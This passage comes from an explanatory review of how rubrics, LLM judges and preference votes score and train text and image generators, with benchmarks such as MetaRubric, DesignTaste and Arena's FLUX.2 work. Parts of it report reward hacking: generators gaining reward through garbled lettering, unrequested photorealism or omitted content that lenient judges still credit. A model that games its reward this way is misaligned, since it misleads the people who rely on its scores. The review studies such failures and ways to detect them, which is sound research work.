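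Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while some about content and facts stayed unmet. This matches the worry about polish, but unequal weights may not be the cause. A small model can quickly learn to use a required format, but a reward can't teach it a fact that it never produces. Giving most of the weight to showing who the bus driver was would increase the reward for meeting that criterion without making it easier to meet.

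The prompts tested instruction-following, not creative work. Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria into groups by keyword, which is a rough method, and chose the best of ten checkpoints using the same 81 prompts on which they report the gain. When GPT-5.4-mini judged newly generated responses, the gain shrank to 0.023 and was no longer statistically significant.

A second experiment had a similar outcome without changing the model's weights. Llama 3.1 8B wrote reviews of ten scientific papers from a vague one-line instruction, and another model rewrote the instruction after seeing which of ten criteria the reviews failed. The average score rose from 0.47 to 0.85. The new reviews were more thorough, but the share that counted as concise fell from 100% to 50%. Between 40% and 60% of the reviews still contained invented details.

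### Writing criteria for each request

A fixed rubric can't include criteria specific to each request, such as whether a particular funeral address has the stories it needs about a bus driver. Zhao and colleagues therefore have Qwen3-32B write a new rubric for every writing request. The model first uses the request's purpose, audience, genre and explicit constraints to propose 15 to 20 criteria, at least half of them specific to that request. It then merges overlapping criteria until five to eight remain. Finally, it describes what a judge should see in the text at each level of each criterion. For an argument, the levels might distinguish evidence that is merely relevant from evidence that supports the conclusion.

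The writing model receives the rubric along with the request. Training first teaches it to imitate the best of five sample answers by Qwen3-32B, then rewards it for high scores on the rubric. To test whether the careful rubric-writing procedure matters, the researchers repeated the experiment with rubrics that Qwen3-32B wrote in a single step. The table gives scores on WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing requests, each with its own criteria.

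| Version of Qwen3-4B | All requests | Literature and art |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.681 | 0.64 |
| Imitation, no rubric | 0.725 | 0.66 |
| Imitation, one-step rubrics | 0.719 | 0.65 |
| Imitation and rewards, one-step rubrics | 0.766 | 0.78 |
| Imitation, multi-step rubrics | 0.816 | 0.77 |
| Imitation and rewards, multi-step rubrics | 0.863 | 0.84 |

One-step rubrics did not improve imitation, but more carefully made ones improved it considerably, so how a rubric is made can matter more than whether there is one. Rewards then added 0.047 with either kind of rubric.

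These gains come from more than training. At test time, a second small model gives the trained model a rubric for each new request, while the original Qwen3-4B gets none. Criteria can also help a model without such training. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's WritingBench score rose from 0.796 to 0.864 when it revised its answers using criteria from the same small model. Part of Writer-R1's success may therefore come from spelling out what the request implies.

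Four human experts also scored anonymised answers, and their average score for the 4B model rose from 0.546 before training to 0.708 after. This is good evidence that the improvement isn't a quirk of one LLM judge. But the experts used the same criteria and scale as the LLM judges, so they could confirm only that the answers met the criteria better, not that the criteria were right for the request.

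Most of the pipeline also depends on one model's standard for good writing. Qwen3-32B reworked the training requests, wrote the rubrics, supplied the sample answers and gave the rewards. If it wrongly treated soaring imagery as a requirement for every funeral address, the error would affect all four, and a person would have to notice it.

### Credit for content that isn't there

Even a well-chosen, properly weighted criterion fails if the judge gives credit for something the text doesn't contain. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, call this "vacuous credit" and study it in medical conversations. In one case, a patient asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

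To see how common this was, the researchers took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion during training. GPT-5.5 removed everything that could satisfy the criterion but kept the general statements. As a control, it also made versions that kept the required content but removed the general statements. The table shows how often each judge still gave credit.

| Judge | Required content removed | General statements removed |
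|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The newer judge detected the missing content more often, but it still gave credit in more than two-thirds of cases. Training on such scores can reward a model for leaving out required content. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B with either judge, the model's reward rose, but its score from a panel of three stronger judges fell. The panel counted a criterion as met only if all three judges agreed.

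A judge like this could undo the effect of the second set of weights in the funeral example. Giving more weight to the purpose of a brief also gives more weight to any false credit for meeting it. If the judge accepts "he touched every life he met" as showing who the man was, Address A gains six points and its reward rises from 0.4 to 1.0, above B's 0.8.

LLM judges can be generous in other ways too. Rao and Callison-Burch tested judges on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. Gemini 3 Flash gave 61 of them the highest rating for satisfaction, compared with 19 in the reference labels. It also recognised only two of the 14 answers labelled too long, which would favour a writer who pads a text with fluent sentences.

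MetaRubric replaces the single score for a criterion with the lowest of three:

score = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

Satisfaction is the judge's ordinary verdict, coverage measures whether the required content is present, and support measures whether the available evidence backs it. The system also rewrites loosely worded criteria during training. "Considers the patient's location" is vague enough that a judge may give credit for nothing specific, so a better wording is "asks for the patient's location", which the judge can check. The system accepts a new wording only if it improves agreement with a reference panel and a separate review finds that the requirement has not changed.

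On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, Qwen3-4B scored 10.56 after ordinary rubric training and 13.02 after MetaRubric. Removing the evidence checks lowered the MetaRubric score by 1.22 points. But a different training algorithm without MetaRubric's changes reached 13.28, so MetaRubric isn't clearly the best way to raise a benchmark score. Each result comes from a single training run.

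All these tasks are medical, and it is easier to identify a missing question about a patient's address than a eulogy's failure to convey the dead man's character. Some creative criteria, such as a respectful tone, don't depend on a single passage that researchers could remove. Others would suit the deletion test well. For example, researchers could cut the daughter's four stories from a eulogy, leave its general praise, and count how often a judge still gives full marks for showing who her father was.

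## Judging and training against the brief itself

Cutting the daughter's stories out of a eulogy tests whether a judge notices what a text contains. Another test keeps the same eulogy and changes the brief. If the score stays the same when the brief asks for a wedding toast, it doesn't measure how well the text meets the brief. Showing raters a prompt does not ensure that their scores depend on it. The professional designers who compared generated adverts and web pages had the prompt on screen throughout, yet by the refinement stage their usability scores closely followed their scores for visual appeal.

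### Swapping the briefs

Suppose poster A is a sober design made for a memorial (brief a), and poster B is a bright one made for a summer fair (brief b). A swap test scores each poster under both briefs. Write s(A, b) for the score of poster A under brief b. Each poster should lose points under the other's brief, so a useful measure is

combined fall = [s(A, a) − s(A, b)] + [s(B, b) − s(B, a)]

The scores in this table are invented.

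| Scorer | A, memorial | A, fair | B, fair | B, memorial | Combined fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the brief a lot of weight | 7 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Has a nearly fixed taste | 6.1 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 0.2 |
| Has a fixed taste but adds 3 points under any memorial brief | 9 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 0 |

Testing only poster A would be misleading. Its score falls by 3 points with the scorer that weighs the brief, but it falls just as much with the scorer that adds 3 points for memorials and ranks the posters the same way whatever the brief. Real reward models trained on comparisons can have such offsets, but testing both posters cancels them.

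A scorer can also respond strongly to the brief and still rate the wrong poster higher. The first scorer in the table would do this if it gave poster B 3 more points under both briefs. HPSv3 may have made the same kind of error with unattractive pictures.

A score may hardly change between two briefs because the poster suits both, as black type on white might suit a memorial and a lecture on war graves. The judge may also give nearly everything full marks, which leaves little room to show a difference. The test therefore needs a scale that leaves room for scores to differ, and two briefs that clearly call for different work according to people who know their purposes and audiences. If the score still doesn't fall when the brief is swapped, it isn't measuring the difference in how well the poster suits each brief, though it may still be a good measure of typography.

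*Poolwise* includes a large swap test of text reward models. For six of them, replacing the original prompt with a random one lowered a response's score by an average of 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. Replacing it with a related task lowered the score by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations, a clearly smaller fall for five of the six models. A stock reply thanking the user for the question scored no better under the original prompts than under random ones, so the falls don't come from the original prompts raising the score of any response. The reward models were responding to the match between prompt and response, but less strongly when the wrong prompt was closer to the right one, and two briefs for the same kind of poster would be closer than these related tasks.

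A score can also depend on the prompt in unwanted ways. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that one of these reward models scored identical responses higher when the prompt's demographic detail was white or male. An equal shift for all responses would not affect preference training. But the reward model also gave a bonus to responses written for the version of the prompt it was scoring, so training would encourage a generator to tailor its answers to race or gender. A swap test would count that bonus as sensitivity to the brief, so people still have to decide whether the client would want the difference in scores.

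### Briefs that leave the appearance open

In *DesignTaste*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six image models 403 briefs based on award-winning designs. One hundred of the designs came from a poster award covering Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 303 came from the 2026 ADC awards, which include packaging, books and illustration. The language model gpt-6.1-sol reconstructed each brief from the winning image and public information about it, keeping the subject and purpose but generally leaving out colour, layout and style. One brief is for a poster announcing a swimming parade on Vienna's Danube Canal. The poster should present the event as a collective swim and say that people need a ticket to join.

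Each model made one image per brief. Gpt-6.1-sol then scored all the images, including the award winners, without being told who made them. It used five scales: thematic expression, creative originality, visual organisation, aesthetic expression and formal completion. Originality counts for 30% of the overall score. The table gives results out of 100.

| Source | Posters: overall | Posters: originality | ADC: overall | ADC: originality |
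|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award winners | 78.3 | 77.2 | 80.3 | 80.2 |
| ArtArk | 79.6 | 71.4 | 80.7 | 75.8 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 75.8 | 63.6 | 79.7 | 74.0 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 75.1 | 62.9 | 79.5 | 73.3 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 75.2 | 65.4 | 77.0 | 72.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Flare | 74.7 | 61.5 | 78.1 | 70.7 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 72.4 | 61.8 | 72.6 | 65.3 |

All six models scored below the award winners on originality, but on posters they all scored 5.8 to 12.8 points higher than the winners on visual organisation. Critics of preference training would expect this combination of tidy layouts and ordinary ideas, though the benchmark can't show what caused it.

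The poster scores are also weak evidence of how well a poster meets its brief. The judge was instructed to treat the brief as background and score the poster's own idea, "not its compliance with the context". This avoids penalizing an award winner for lacking a detail that gpt-6.1-sol had only inferred, but it also means a poster for the wrong event might lose very few points. A swap test could measure this by rescoring the swimming posters under the brief for an art festival.

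For the ADC tasks, the judge did consider whether a design was a plausible response to its subject, audience and use. On this scale, the closest to a measure of fitness, the judge scored five of the six models slightly above the award-winning professionals and Seedream 5.0 Pro below them.

The judge's reliability is uncertain because Chen and colleagues report no check of its scores against designers' ratings. The judge also wrote the briefs, so if it misread a winning design, the error could affect both the brief and the score. It may also have recognised some of the winning works, which are public. It gave the winning swimming poster 67.0, the lowest score of the seven, and ArtArk's version 82.5. ArtArk's version may be better, but the award jury never compared the two. A more useful check would be to have the judge score winning and rejected entries from the same competition.

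ArtArk was the only model to beat the award winners overall, and on the ADC tasks its lead was only 0.4 points. It scored higher than the winner on 148 of those tasks and lower on 141. Its overall lead would disappear if originality counted for more than about 36% of the score on the ADC tasks or 43% on posters. A GitHub account called ArtArk-AI hosts the benchmark's code and data, which suggests the authors have a connection to the winning model. They chose the judge, the scales and the weights, so ArtArk's small lead needs independent confirmation. The originality gap is more credible because it counts against ArtArk too.

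### Meeting the criteria with much the same design

*Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) scored designs directly on what their briefs asked for. Fifteen language models each designed 160 web screens, and every brief had its own list of yes-or-no criteria. The 18 criteria for a mortgage application form include a purchase price of exactly $420,000 and a button or other control for moving to the next step. If the form shows a loan amount, it must be $336,000, the price minus the down payment.

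All fifteen models met more than 90% of the criteria on average. Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 99.2%, ahead of the human designers at 98.0%, and MiniMax M3 was last with 93.4%. The researchers later tested 18 weaker models, and 12 of them fell below 90%.

An average of over 90% is less impressive if a client needs every criterion met. If failures were independent, an average of 99.2% across 18 criteria would mean about 87% of designs met all of them, and an average of 93.4% would mean about 29% did. The real shares are probably higher, because failures tend to cluster in the same designs.

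The benchmark also measures how much a model's design changes when the brief changes. Each of the 80 tasks has two briefs with the same goal and type of screen but a different product and content. The measure, called creative range, is the average of 1 − S over the tasks, where S is the similarity of the model's two designs, from 0 to 1. S mostly compares layout, section by section, with colour counting for 10%, and largely ignores changes in wording and icons. Creative range differs from a swap test, which changes the brief but keeps the output fixed to see whether the score changes.

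The models averaged 0.581 for creative range, and the human designs averaged 0.902. A model's designs for two unrelated tasks differed by 0.811 on average. GPT-6 Astra met 99.1% of the criteria but had the lowest creative range, 0.472, so it tended to put the right names and figures into much the same layout. It still ranks first overall because creative range makes up only a tenth of the diversity measure, which is half of the overall score.

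A model with a low creative range may still meet its briefs, since a clinic and a bank can reasonably have similar settings pages. A model that chose layouts at random would score well on this measure. The human figure is also hard to interpret. Several designers contributed, adapting published designs as they worked, so two designs may differ because different people made them or started from different examples. In a better comparison, each designer would answer both briefs, and people who know the products would judge whether the changes helped. Rusia and colleagues all work for Kombai, which makes AI products for interface design and so has an interest in showing that general models are repetitive.

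On screens like these, the strongest models meet nearly all the checkable criteria for fitness, so the criteria can hardly separate them from one another or from people. But neither the criteria nor creative range measures whether the mortgage form would reassure a nervous first-time buyer. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether models succeed or fail at the rest of fitness.

### Training on votes and prompts together

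If a checklist covers only part of fitness and votes mostly measure appeal, a developer might train on both. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, tried this with the image model FLUX.2 [dev]. They work at Arena, the company behind the LM Arena votes, and used four kinds of reward or safeguard:

- **Votes.** A Bradley–Terry reward model learned from about 5 million public votes on images by more than 100 models. In parallel runs, PickScore took its place.
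- **Requested content.** A judge model answered about 18 yes-or-no questions per prompt, on matters such as objects, colours and style.
- **Unwanted additions.** Another checklist penalised extras that the prompt didn't ask for, but only when a classifier had labelled the prompt "strict".
- **Reward hacking.** Detectors looked for two ways in which the generator had learned to raise its score with unwanted features: garbled lettering, and photographic realism in pictures meant to have another style.

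The researchers put the first three scores on a common scale by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation, then added them with equal weights. If a detector found a fault, it cancelled any positive score from the vote-trained model but subtracted nothing more. For example, an image with +1.2 from votes, −0.5 for requested content and +0.3 for avoiding additions would get 1.0 in total, or −0.2 if it had garbled lettering. Avoiding a fault earned nothing, so the generator couldn't collect points just by satisfying the detectors. When the researchers did award points for avoiding faults, the win rate in Gemini's comparisons was 53% instead of 63%.

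The table shows how often two LLM judges preferred the trained model to the original on 1,000 user prompts. The runs that used votes all used the Arena reward model.

| Training reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 51% | 42% |
| Requested content only | 37% | 37% |
| Votes and requested content | 59% | 56% |
| Votes, content, additions penalty on all prompts | 60% | 56% |
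| Votes, content, additions penalty on strict prompts | 64% | 56% |
| Votes, content, strict-prompt penalty, hacking detectors | 63% | 57% |
| Average of the models with and without detectors | 66% | 57% |

Training on votes alone added generic decoration to pictures and removed requested content, and Gemini's scores for faithfulness to the prompt kept falling as training went on. Training on requested content alone washed out detail and sometimes lost the requested style. Training on both restored the missing objects but left unrequested decoration. Penalizing additions on every prompt removed some of that decoration, but could also flatten a harmless background to plain white. Restricting the penalty to strict prompts largely avoided this. Adding the detectors didn't raise the overall win rate, but the resulting model won more often on faithfulness and clean lettering.

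More votes helped when the other rewards were also used. Training on votes, content and the strict-prompt penalty together won 54% of Gemini's comparisons when the reward model was trained on only 10,000 votes, and 64% when it was trained on the full set. But even 5 million votes did not make up for leaving out the content checks. On Ideogram-4, a stronger starting model, training on votes alone won 27% of comparisons, while the combination won 55%.

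These win rates are probably a little high, because Ban and colleagues chose the best of five checkpoints on the same 1,000 prompts. Each result also comes from a single training run. On 791 prompts from another benchmark, the averaged model won 60% of Gemini's comparisons. In public voting on Arena's leaderboard, FLUX.2's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,202, which corresponds to winning about 60% of votes against the original. This is good evidence that adding prompt checks does not sacrifice general appeal, but weaker evidence that the model meets the brief, because the reward model was trained on the same kind of public vote.

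The prompts also differed from most commissions because the filter's instructions favoured visual descriptions over requests for marketing, logos or slides, so few are likely to have stated a purpose or an audience. Writing systems can combine rewards in a similar way. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses a rubric for each prompt, an overall quality score, and code that checks exact requirements such as length.

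### Does strict scoring make work too literal?

A designer might object that scoring work against its brief rewards literal answers and discourages invention. The results for the model trained only on requested content support this objection, since both judges preferred the original model's pictures nearly two-thirds of the time.

In one example, though, the literal picture also broke the brief. The prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a forgotten cup of tea. The model trained on votes and requested content also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Ban and colleagues suggest that extra objects make the requested ideas easier to recognise. Scoring the picture on whether it contains toys would reward the horse, so a stricter check on whether toys appear only in the steam would have helped.

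The flat white backgrounds came from a different mistake, treating everything the prompt left out as forbidden. A request for a country road in an Impressionist style leaves room for flowers or a passer-by. The classifier tries to identify such prompts. It labels "cat in red moccasins" as open and a pixel-art spaceship "with no background" as strict. Two authors labelled 400 prompts and agreed with the classifier on 89.5% of them about whether the prompt was strict. The classifier missed 22 of the 122 prompts they called strict and labelled 20 others strict.

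Using the classifier raised the win rate by 4 to 11 percentage points in three of the four comparisons. It made almost no difference in the fourth, which used the Arena reward model with GPT-5.4 as judge. The objection is therefore strong against a checklist used alone, but weaker against scoring that also allows for what the brief leaves open. The poster judge in *DesignTaste* avoided literalism more simply, by not scoring compliance, but it also lost most of the information about fitness.

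Briefs that call for the same objects would be a harder test of the combined reward. A memorial and a retirement party might both need a poster with a man's portrait, his name and a date. Their checklists would be nearly identical, so one picture could score almost the same under both briefs unless the vote-trained model scored it differently for each. A developer could add the question "Would his family find this respectful?" to the memorial checklist, but would have to show that the judge's answers match the family's.
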